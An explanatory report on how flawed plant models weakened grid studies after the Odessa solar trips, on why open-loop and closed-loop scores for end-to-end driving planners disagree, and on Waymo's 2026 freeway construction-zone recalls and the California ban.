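The June 2022 short circuit on the 345-kilovolt system near Odessa, Texas, was a routine fault, but the grid lost 2,555 MW of generation, according to pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026). The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, fell to 59.7.

Solar plants accounted for two thirds of the loss. ERCOT (2022), the operator of most of the Texas grid, counted 14 sites that each lost more than 10 MW, for a combined loss of 1,709 MW, excluding output that returned within a second of the fault ending. Another 309 MW came from a gas plant near the Rio Grande Valley in south Texas. Its gas turbine tripped after losing excitation, the current that magnetises a generator's rotor, and its steam turbine then lost its steam supply. About a month later, ERCOT was still investigating the cause. The remaining 540 MW or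 so came from a gas plant next to the fault.

Some of the inverters shut down in response to a brief surge in current or voltage. Others responded to a phase jump, which is a sudden shift in the timing of the grid's voltage wave, or to an abnormal voltage on their direct-current side. Limits on these quantities protect the equipment, but a fault many kilometres away can cause a shutdown if a limit is too tight or the inverter acts on a single momentary reading.

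A similar failure had happened in May 2021, when another fault near Odessa cut solar output by 1,112 MW. Nine of the 14 sites that failed in 2022 had also lost output in 2021. According to ERCOT, the other five had been offline, still in commissioning or able to ride through the earlier fault. So the operator had direct evidence of a problem at most of these sites for over a year before they failed again.

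After the second event, engineers tested whether the plants' models could reproduce what had happened. Shattuck's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that none of the models of either kind could recreate its plant's ride-through behaviour, and puts the capacity involved at about 1,700 MW. Shattuck was a senior engineer at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards that FERC approves. Shattuck adds that inaccurate models were a key finding of NERC's report on the disturbance. In a later summary, NERC (2025) writes that several of its disturbance reports examined the models of affected plants and found systemic inaccuracies.

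### Why the models were wrong

Switching to EMT models would not have been enough, since Shattuck's criticism covers them too. A simulation can model a fault microsecond by microsecond and still produce the wrong result if it uses the wrong settings or omits the function that shut the plant down.

Some of the error comes from generic models. Software for grid studies includes standard models, which engineers adjust to resemble a particular plant. NERC considers these acceptable for modeling an entire interconnected grid, but recommends equipment-specific models for detailed reliability studies. Owners should submit both, but only 7% do, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*.

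Even a suitable model needs the parameter values that technicians set at the plant. For 150 inverter-based plants, NERC compared the field settings that owners reported with the values in three places: a form on which owners listed their model's parameters, the model files they submitted, and the models that planners use for the whole grid. The table gives the share of values that matched the reported field settings.

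| Setting | Owner's list of model parameters | Owner's model file | Grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Response to high frequency | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| Response to low frequency | 42% | 41% | 46% |
| Size of frequency drop the plant ignores | 43% | 42% | 35% |

Most models correctly showed whether a plant adjusted its output when the frequency changed, but more than half had the wrong value for how strongly it did so. The settings in the table control frequency response rather than tripping, so they do not explain the Odessa losses. But the errors suggest that planners cannot assume the numbers in a plant's model are correct. The owners also supplied the field settings, some of which may have been wrong too.

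Other models lacked a protective function. Most inverters stay in step with the grid by using a phase-locked loop, a control that tracks the timing of the voltage wave, and some plants trip if this control loses track. About a quarter of the plants covered by NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023) used this protection with a threshold that made unnecessary trips more likely during ordinary faults. Positive-sequence simulations do not include the function, and older EMT models generally omit it too. A model without it cannot show the plant tripping for this reason, however accurate its other parameters are.

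A correct model can also become wrong after approval if a technician changes a setting or a firmware update returns control parameters to their factory values. NERC's 2025 industry alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, asks owners to guard against such resets and to report changes to planners before making them. It gives no figure for how often models become wrong in this way. Owners would often struggle to notice these changes, because several large owners had difficulty obtaining basic plant controller settings when NERC asked for them, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form.

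Finally, the checks on a model can be too easy. A model may run without crashing and respond correctly to a small change in voltage but still be wrong about a severe fault, because small changes do not activate the protective functions. Testing a real plant with a severe fault is risky, as NERC told FERC when it argued against requiring owners of some older plants to develop their own EMT models. Those owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to find out how they respond. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from real disturbances, and engineers can use it only if the plant recorded what happened.

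### Wrong settings in the plants themselves

Inaccurate models kept engineers from finding out that the solar plants would trip, though the models did not cause the trips. If they had contained the plants' real limits, simulated faults could have revealed the problem in time for owners to change the settings or planners to prepare for the loss of generation.

Many plants had stricter protection limits than their equipment needed. In the data that owners sent to NERC in 2024, about two thirds of the protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability. In an earlier survey, NERC (2023) found about 5,200 MW of plants with settings inside the "no trip zone", the range of voltages and frequencies in which a NERC standard prohibited protection from disconnecting a plant. Some trips were avoidable without new hardware.

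The five largest manufacturers supplied 83% of the inverter capacity in NERC's 2024 data, so an unsuitable default setting in one product could affect plants in many places with different owners. This limits what planners can learn by studying each new plant separately, because a plant that poses little risk alone may trip together with others like it.

### Ten disturbances and three alerts

NERC analysed ten large disturbances between 2016 and 2024 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output, so Odessa was not an isolated case. The plants lost about 15,000 MW in total, two thirds of it since 2020. The number of such plants grew quickly over this period, so the rising losses do not show that individual plants became less reliable. Planning studies had not predicted the disturbances, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies afterwards.

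NERC issues alerts at three levels. Level 2 alerts contain recommendations, and Level 3 alerts contain what it calls essential actions. NERC issued a Level 2 alert on the performance of solar plants in March 2023 and another on the quality of their models in June 2024. So few owners returned their data for the second alert that NERC extended the deadline from September to November. It also found that owners were not following its earlier voluntary recommendations.

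In May 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued a Level 3 alert with four essential actions. It called on transmission owners and planners to publish specific performance requirements, including how plants must behave during and after a fault. Planners should also ask for evidence that models match measurements of the actual equipment, and grid companies should review plants already in service. Plant owners should keep their models up to date and consistent with the equipment they installed.

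Recipients had to answer NERC's questions by 18 August 2025, but they faced no penalty for failing to carry out the actions, which is a considerable weakness given how owners had responded to earlier recommendations. NERC planned to send FERC an anonymised summary of the answers, but the results do not appear to be public. In February 2026, ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) recorded that the regional reliability body for Texas would follow up on the responses.

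According to the same minutes, no ride-through failure on the Texas grid reached 500 MW in 2025. Repairs and better settings may have helped, but one year is a short test. By the rule of three, a year without failures that large is still compatible with an average of up to three a year.

### Standards as of late 2026

Mandatory standards are replacing the voluntary approach. In October 2023, FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* ordered NERC to write standards for data sharing, model validation, grid studies and plant performance, and submit them all by 4 November 2026.

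The performance standard PRC-028 requires larger plants to record disturbances for two seconds at a minimum of 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 a second, which gives engineers the measurements they need to validate a model. PRC-029 requires plants to ride through defined changes in voltage and frequency. The older rule, PRC-024, governed protection settings, so a plant with acceptable voltage and frequency settings could still trip because of a phase jump. FERC approved PRC-029 in 2025 with an exemption for some older plants, and NERC has since reopened it for revision, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026).

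In February 2026, FERC approved five further standards on data and models. One, MOD-026-2, requires owners to verify and validate their dynamic models. Another, MOD-033-3, requires planners to compare their grid models with the real grid's behaviour at least every 24 months, including both normal power flows and the response to an actual disturbance.

Six grid operators objected to an exemption in MOD-026-2 that lets owners of existing plants omit an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. They argued that planners could not then accurately assess grids with many inverters, and that owners could obtain the models more easily than planners. FERC kept the exemption because developing such models would be costly and risky, and planners can use generic ones instead. It expects the exemption to affect few plants, but for those plants, planners would still depend on the kind of generic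 model that contributed to the problem.

The standards for planning and operational studies were the last part of the programme. In July 2026, NERC was still collecting comments on a second draft of the standard for operational studies, according to a compliance update from PJM (2026), a grid operator in the eastern United States. These standards matter because an accurate model helps only if planners use it to study the right faults.

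Similar modelling problems are appearing on the demand side. Data centres can reduce their consumption by large amounts within seconds, faster than a control room can respond. Grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads, so in May 2026 NERC issued another Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted proposed requirements to FERC in November.

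### Which tests of agents this affects

The ten disturbances provide no direct evidence about learned controllers or language models, but errors in a simulator's plant models also make its tests of an agent less reliable. If an agent is trained to keep a grid stable after short circuits in a simulator where solar plants always keep running, it might not learn to hold generation in reserve for their loss. It could then handle thousands of simulated faults and still fail when a real one shuts the plants down.

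The problem affects dynamic studies, which calculate what happens in the moments after a fault, such as whether generators stay in step, voltage recovers and plants keep operating. The agents that ranked short circuits by severity and repaired a solar plant's model did this kind of work. Given the model failures at Odessa, the repaired model may not match a real plant during a severe fault.

Grid2Op, the search for dangerous pairs of outages and the Elia topology program all use steady-state studies, which calculate how power divides among the lines once the grid has settled. Their equations do not predict how an inverter behaves during a fault, so the Odessa failures do not refute them. But the user has to specify which plants are still running. If a study removes one line and leaves every solar plant in service, it may calculate the flows correctly for a situation that will not occur. A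 planner who knows that a fault could trip several plants can add their combined loss to the list of contingencies, and the same program can calculate the resulting flows.

Before a developer evaluates an agent in dynamic simulations, engineers can use the recordings required by PRC-028 to replay real disturbances through the simulator's plant models and correct any models that do not match the recordings. They can also make some simulated plants trip unexpectedly to see whether the agent copes when a model is wrong. These steps do not cover every possible fault, but they test assumptions that more runs in an unchanged simulator would not test.

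## Vehicles: driving software scored on recordings and in simulation

Recordings are also the cheapest way to test driving software. Researchers have many hours of camera images from cars with human drivers, and they can run the software on any moment in a recording to see where it would drive next. The planner is the part of the software that chooses this path. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data into a path for the next few seconds.

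A test on recordings is open-loop because the car follows the human driver's recorded path, whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Open-loop tests are fast and easy to repeat, while a closed-loop test can take hours for each planner and its results depend on the simulator.

### Distance from the human driver's path

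The traditional open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones:

ADE = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)) / T

where d(t) is the distance in metres at time step t. A lower error counts as better.

Suppose a car travels at 6 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing at the edge of the lane, 15 metres ahead. The human driver steers slightly to the left and passes with 40 centimetres to spare, covering 6, 12, 18 and 24 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. One planner brakes and stops safely, reaching 5, 8, 9 and 9 metres. If we ignore the small sideways difference, it is 1, 4, 9 and 15 metres behind the driver, an average error of 7.25 metres. Another planner copies the driver's speed but stays half a metre further to the right. It hits the pedestrian, yet its average error is only 0.5 metres.

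### How small errors grow

Most end-to-end planners learn by imitating human drivers, so their training data mainly contain situations that human drivers get into. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a planner driving the car itself has to deal with situations its own decisions create. If the human drivers always kept near the middle of the lane, the planner has no examples of how to return from the edge.

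At 10 metres per second, a car pointing 2 degrees off course moves about 35 centimetres sideways every second. In an open-loop test this error cannot build up, because each new image comes from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test the car is 1.4 metres off course after four seconds unless the planner corrects its heading.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference at road junctions with the planner py123d_garage. The planner's path left a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path in 2% to 3% of the images when it planned from the human's recorded positions, and in 12% when it drove the car itself. Errors also build up on straight roads, but most planners correct them there by steering back.

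### Planning without cameras

Researchers used to compare end-to-end planners mainly by their displacement error on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a simple network that took 21 numbers as input and no camera images. The numbers gave the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command such as turn left. The command depended on where the human driver went over the next three seconds, so it revealed part of the path the network had to predict.

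*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a similar network performed strongly on nuScenes, and attributed this to an unbalanced dataset. About 75% of nuScenes is simple driving straight ahead, according to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), and a car going straight at a steady speed will usually still be doing so three seconds later. Planners with cameras relied on the same information. Setting the speed input of VAD, a widely used planner, to zero raised its displacement error by more than 800%.

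Displacement error also predicts closed-loop driving performance poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared displacement error with closed-loop scores for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only seven planners. UniAD, another widely used planner, had the lowest error of the seven and the second-lowest closed-loop score.

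Researchers began to score plans by what would happen if the car followed them, instead of by how closely they resembled a human driver's. They also tested more planners in closed loop. NAVSIM became the usual benchmark for the first approach and Bench2Drive for the second. Both were published in 2024.

### The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores

NAVSIM still uses recordings. The planner sees real sensor data and proposes one path for the next four seconds, and a simulated car then follows that path. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the simulation is non-reactive, so other vehicles move exactly as they did in the recording. The score for each scene is

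score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying within the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC (time to collision) measures whether the car keeps a safe margin, and C measures comfort. All five terms lie between 0 and 1.

A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks for the other terms scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, however well it does on everything else. A plan that makes no progress but gets full marks for the other terms scores 7/12, or 0.58, so excessive caution lowers the score much less than a crash does.

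*S2Planner* (2026) warns that the formula works for single scenes but not for averages. Applying it to UniAD's average terms, for example, would give a score of about 79, but UniAD's actual NAVSIM score is 83.4. The difference is larger than the gap between many competing planners.

In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, where other vehicles react to the planner. The routes cover 44 kinds of difficult situation. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, and the final score is the average over all routes. The factor is 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, so a planner that does both but reaches the end scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the planner completes without any infraction.

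### Comparing eight planners

To find out whether NAVSIM predicts closed-loop driving, Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 planners. Eight had complete data from both benchmarks.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision term | Progress term | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
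| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put systems in the same order, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a planner's two ranks and n is the number of planners,

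ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Of the eight planners, three have the same rank on both benchmarks, four move by one place, and SafeDrive moves by two. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. The separate terms correlate with the driving score at 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying in the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collisions.

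With only eight planners, the correlations are uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.55 to 0.98 for the total score, 0.31 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for collisions. The total score is therefore very likely to be related to closed-loop driving, but the correlation could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. There is not enough data to show that progress is a better predictor than collisions.

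Adding three more planners lowers the correlation between the two scores from 0.90 to 0.63. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a NAVSIM score of 94.9 for EvaDrive, higher than any of the first eight planners, but a driving score of only 65.0. AutoVLA scores 89.1 and 78.8, and DriveDPO 90.0 and 62.0. Some of the drop may come from mismatched data, since Wang and colleagues excluded planners whose configurations differed between the two benchmarks, and the configurations of these three may differ.

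The correlation is also weaker among the leading planners, at 0.60 for the five of the original eight with the highest NAVSIM scores. A sample of five is too small to distinguish that from zero. Driving scores also vary by about 5 points when the same planner repeats the test, nearly as much as the gap between SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower closed-loop rank to its caution, which they say leads to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. Their data give this explanation little support. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtook it. The driving scores also come from a version of the Bench2Drive protocol that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

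### Why the collision term cannot rank planners

Seven of the eight collision terms lie between 97.8 and 98.6. If two planners each collide in about 1.5% of 10,000 independent scenes, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. The gap between SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim is 0.1 points, so chance alone could reverse their order.

A score is saturated when most systems are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that scores above 99 on both the collision and drivable-area terms and beats the human driver's total score on NAVSIM. The collision term now varies too little between systems to predict much, so the correlation of 0.45 does not mean that avoiding collisions matters little in closed loop.

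More dangerous scenes distinguish better between planners. Gao and colleagues cite a test based on European crash-safety procedures in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%, although UniAD scores 97.8 on NAVSIM's collision term. The two UniAD results may come from differently trained versions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In another test they cite, with 28 kinds of dangerous event, the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner that follows hand-written rules.

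### Why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

Gao and colleagues studied ordinary turns at junctions, collecting 269 from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Four leading planners produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of the turns in NAVSIM. In closed loop, those four and two others completed 36% of turns on average, even though the rule for passing was less strict. Replays of the human drives succeeded on 88% to 100% of turns. In most of the planners' failures, the car left the road or hit something beside it, while about a tenth were at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

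In HUGSIM, each planner attempted every turn from eight slightly different starting positions. The same planner often passed from one start and failed from another, although the two approaches to the junction looked alike. The runs differed inside the junction, where the car's heading in the failed runs was a few degrees off and the planner corrected it too little.

Two experiments support this diagnosis. In the first, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Three planners then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car was rotated towards one side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. In the second, the researchers rotated the plans from 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, which fixed 36 of the turns. Rotations of the same size in a random direction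 fixed three.

NAVSIM does not detect this weakness because it starts each plan from a position on or near the human driver's path. Training on the planner's own mistakes helps. Gao and colleagues adapted an open-source lane-keeping model, first on recordings of human driving, then on situations the model had reached while driving in AlpaSim. The model completed 51% of the AlpaSim turns after the first stage and 76% after the second.

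Training in a simulator can also change how planners rank. In *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DrivoR had the best NAVSIM score of six planners, 93.7, but scored only 0.35 out of 1 on AlpaSim. The two planners that had trained in AlpaSim scored 0.77 and 0.91 there, and about 88.5 on NAVSIM. The researchers declined to calculate a rank correlation from six planners, two of which had trained in the test simulator.

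Other causes have less to do with the planner's own errors. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that recorded traffic cannot react, so an open-loop test may miss the danger of cutting in front of another car. They add that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes plans that score well in open loop but would be hard for a controller to follow.

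### Errors in closed-loop tests

Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces the planner's steering with steering toward the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When they disabled this function on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52.

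They also tested a program that ignored all sensor data, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points. It scored 48.6, close to both planners' original scores, so this closed-loop test partly repeated the nuScenes problem of 2023. UniAD already had the lowest driving score of the eight planners in the correlation study, so lowering it further would not change its rank, but the same correction could change the order of the other seven.

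Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different fault. It measures the share of one-second segments with gentle movement, so a stuck car gets full marks for every second it stands still. Across eight planners, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97.

The same planner can also perform differently in different simulators. In the *LaWanle* tests, the planner WA-JEPA completed 68% of turns in HUGSIM but 9% in AlpaSim. Five of the seven planners had a "home" simulator, where their developers had trained them or reported results. These five completed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% in the other two simulators. *RECAST* (2026) changed how a simulator drew the other cars and got different outcomes from the same planner.

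### Comparing simulation with real driving

Tests on real vehicles are expensive and need permits and safety drivers, so most academic groups cannot run them. Yang and colleagues found a few published examples, but they are hard to compare because they used different vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures.

The available studies show that simulated images can be good enough for some purposes. *RealEngine* (2025) tested planners on real sensor data and on simulated versions of the same scenes, and their NAVSIM scores differed by only about 1%. The comparison excluded scenes with a score of zero, and because it was open-loop, it did not test whether errors build up in the same way. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one driving system in closed loop on a real vehicle, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with images reconstructed from real recordings. In preliminary results, the system never completed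 the scenario in the ordinary simulator but always completed it with reconstructed images, which also brought its path closer to the real vehicle's.

Besides producing realistic images, a simulator must make its car move like the real one. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that the same command produces different motion when vehicles differ in wheelbase, steering, tyre grip or response delay. A planner trained on the simulated car may therefore steer too much or too late in a real one.

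*Sim2Val* (2025) offers the most direct comparison between simulation and road tests. It took events from real drives by an end-to-end planner, such as intersections, bends and stops, and recreated each one in simulation. The simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the planner drive for eight seconds. Measures such as distance from the lane centre and distance to the nearest road user correlated highly between simulation and road. But these measures describe ordinary driving, and agreement on them does not show that the simulator predicts crashes.

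### Ranking planners and estimating failure rates

Open-loop scores are still useful because developers may have hundreds of planner versions and cannot run a long simulation for each. NAVSIM predicts closed-loop rankings much better than displacement error does. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes the second version of NAVSIM, also reports a strong correlation with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, another driving simulator. The second version adds scenes that start near where the human driver was four seconds later, to test how planners handle small deviations.

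The scores are probably more reliable for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures had a regular mathematical relationship within one family of networks, but not across families. Guan and colleagues recommend choosing between unrelated planners by combining a test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which traffic reacts.

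Neither kind of test gives the failure rate that a taxi operator needs. NAVSIM's collision rate cannot be converted into collisions per hour, because its scenes are not a representative sample of driving and its traffic cannot avoid the car. If it could, a collision in 1.5% of four-second scenes would mean more than 13 collisions an hour. Bench2Drive consists of deliberately difficult situations, so its failure rate does not apply to ordinary trips either. By the rule of three, even a perfect run on its 220 routes would be consistent with failure on up to 1.4% of similar routes. The best of the eight planners in the correlation study completed only 70% without an infraction.

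Simulation can make road tests more informative if engineers know how closely the two agree. The method in *Sim2Val* runs the same events on the road and in simulation, then uses many additional simulated events to reduce the uncertainty of the road results. At best, this reduces the number of road tests needed to 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. With ρ² = 0.5, the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for estimating a fatality rate to within 20% could fall to 4.4 billion. A much larger reduction would require a simulator that predicts fatal crashes very accurately, and checking its accuracy would require data on real crashes.

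## Vehicles: Waymo's freeway service and the closed-lane incidents of 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has far more data on real crashes than most developers because its cars have driven over 270 million miles without a person at the wheel. In November 2025 it began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A year later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones. Over the same period, Waymo reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

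### Testing before the launch

Waymo tested freeway driving on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. From January 2024 its employees rode in driverless cars on freeways around Phoenix, almost two years before the public could. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

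For most of a freeway trip, a car only has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, so test cars can drive thousands of miles without incident. Waymo's engineers explained that critical events are rarer on freeways than on city streets, so ordinary driving gives them fewer chances to see how the software handles them. The engineers have to stage these events on a closed course or simulate them, which requires thinking of them in advance.

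Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, told reporters before the launch that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity on freeways can differ from what cars meet on city streets. Construction and police activity led to the ban a year later. Waymo had identified both hazards, but its tests did not prepare the cars for some of the forms they took.

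Waymo has published its general approach to deciding when software is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a review that combines hazard analysis, staged scenarios, simulated deployments and road tests with engineering judgement about the particular operational design domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) proposes criteria for approving each new software release, including predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests and compliance with traffic rules. Reviewers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so they can approve a release even though they expect some failures in service.

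### Closed lanes in April and May 2026

Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which requires companies to explain the defect behind a recall. On 11 April, one of Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars noticed and responded to closures.

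On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered an active construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger on a ride that month, told CBS News that his car sped up with construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a person. Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cameras or object detection might help with the first problem but not the second, in which the car may register the cones and drive between them anyway.

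Waymo owns the cars, so a recall does not involve taking them to a dealer. The company installed new software from 16 to 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more priority over other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

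Sources differ on when Waymo returned to freeways. In the filing, Waymo gave the date as 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. The earlier date probably refers to driving without public passengers. According to KJZZ's *After a 2-month pause for updates, Waymos gradually return to Phoenix freeways* (2026), public rides resumed first in Phoenix, with other cities to follow. In September, Waymo extended freeway service to Austin.

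### The second series of incidents

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November, according to a later filing cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, cited two events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The three incidents that Waymo dated 9 November may be separate, or Waymo and the DMV may have dated the same event differently.

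The other event happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, when the highway patrol was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while colleagues clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls finding the manoeuvre confusing at first, but slowing down and staying behind the police. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

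The DMV issued its order on 11 November and made it public on 17 November. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the workers in the construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to those in May. The ban stays in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

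Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It announced the new recalls on 20 November, having filed them the day before, as The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent repair, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

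Such a repair is difficult to test on the road because the failures are infrequent. In the six months between the public launch and the May pause, the June filing lists incidents on three dates, or about one every two months. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about six months of incident-free service to show with 95% confidence that the new software had brought the rate below that level. Public rides had been back for only about two months when the October incidents began. The six-month estimate is rough because the fleet was growing and the filing mentions other events without listing them. Staged and simulated closures can provide evidence sooner, but only for the kinds of closure engineers include.

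Each repair also addressed the latest kind of failure. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix incidents dealt with awareness of closures, including planned ones, but a month later its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. The June software handled emergency vehicles better when the car detected a possible construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of freeway. Waymo attributed the autumn entries to "unusual circumstances", which leaves open whether the old fault had returned or a new problem had arisen.

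### School buses, floods and a hidden police officer

Closed lanes were one of several problems that led Waymo to recall its cars between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Failure | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Car stops for a school bus, then passes it too early | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slows for a flooded lane but does not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April |
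| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Car enters a freeway construction zone | New software, 16–29 June |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Car enters a closed freeway lane | No driverless freeway trips |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Car moves off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | New software, mid-September to 6 November |

The school bus failure began with a software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this before the prediction software changed, so miles driven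 with earlier releases did not reveal the problem.

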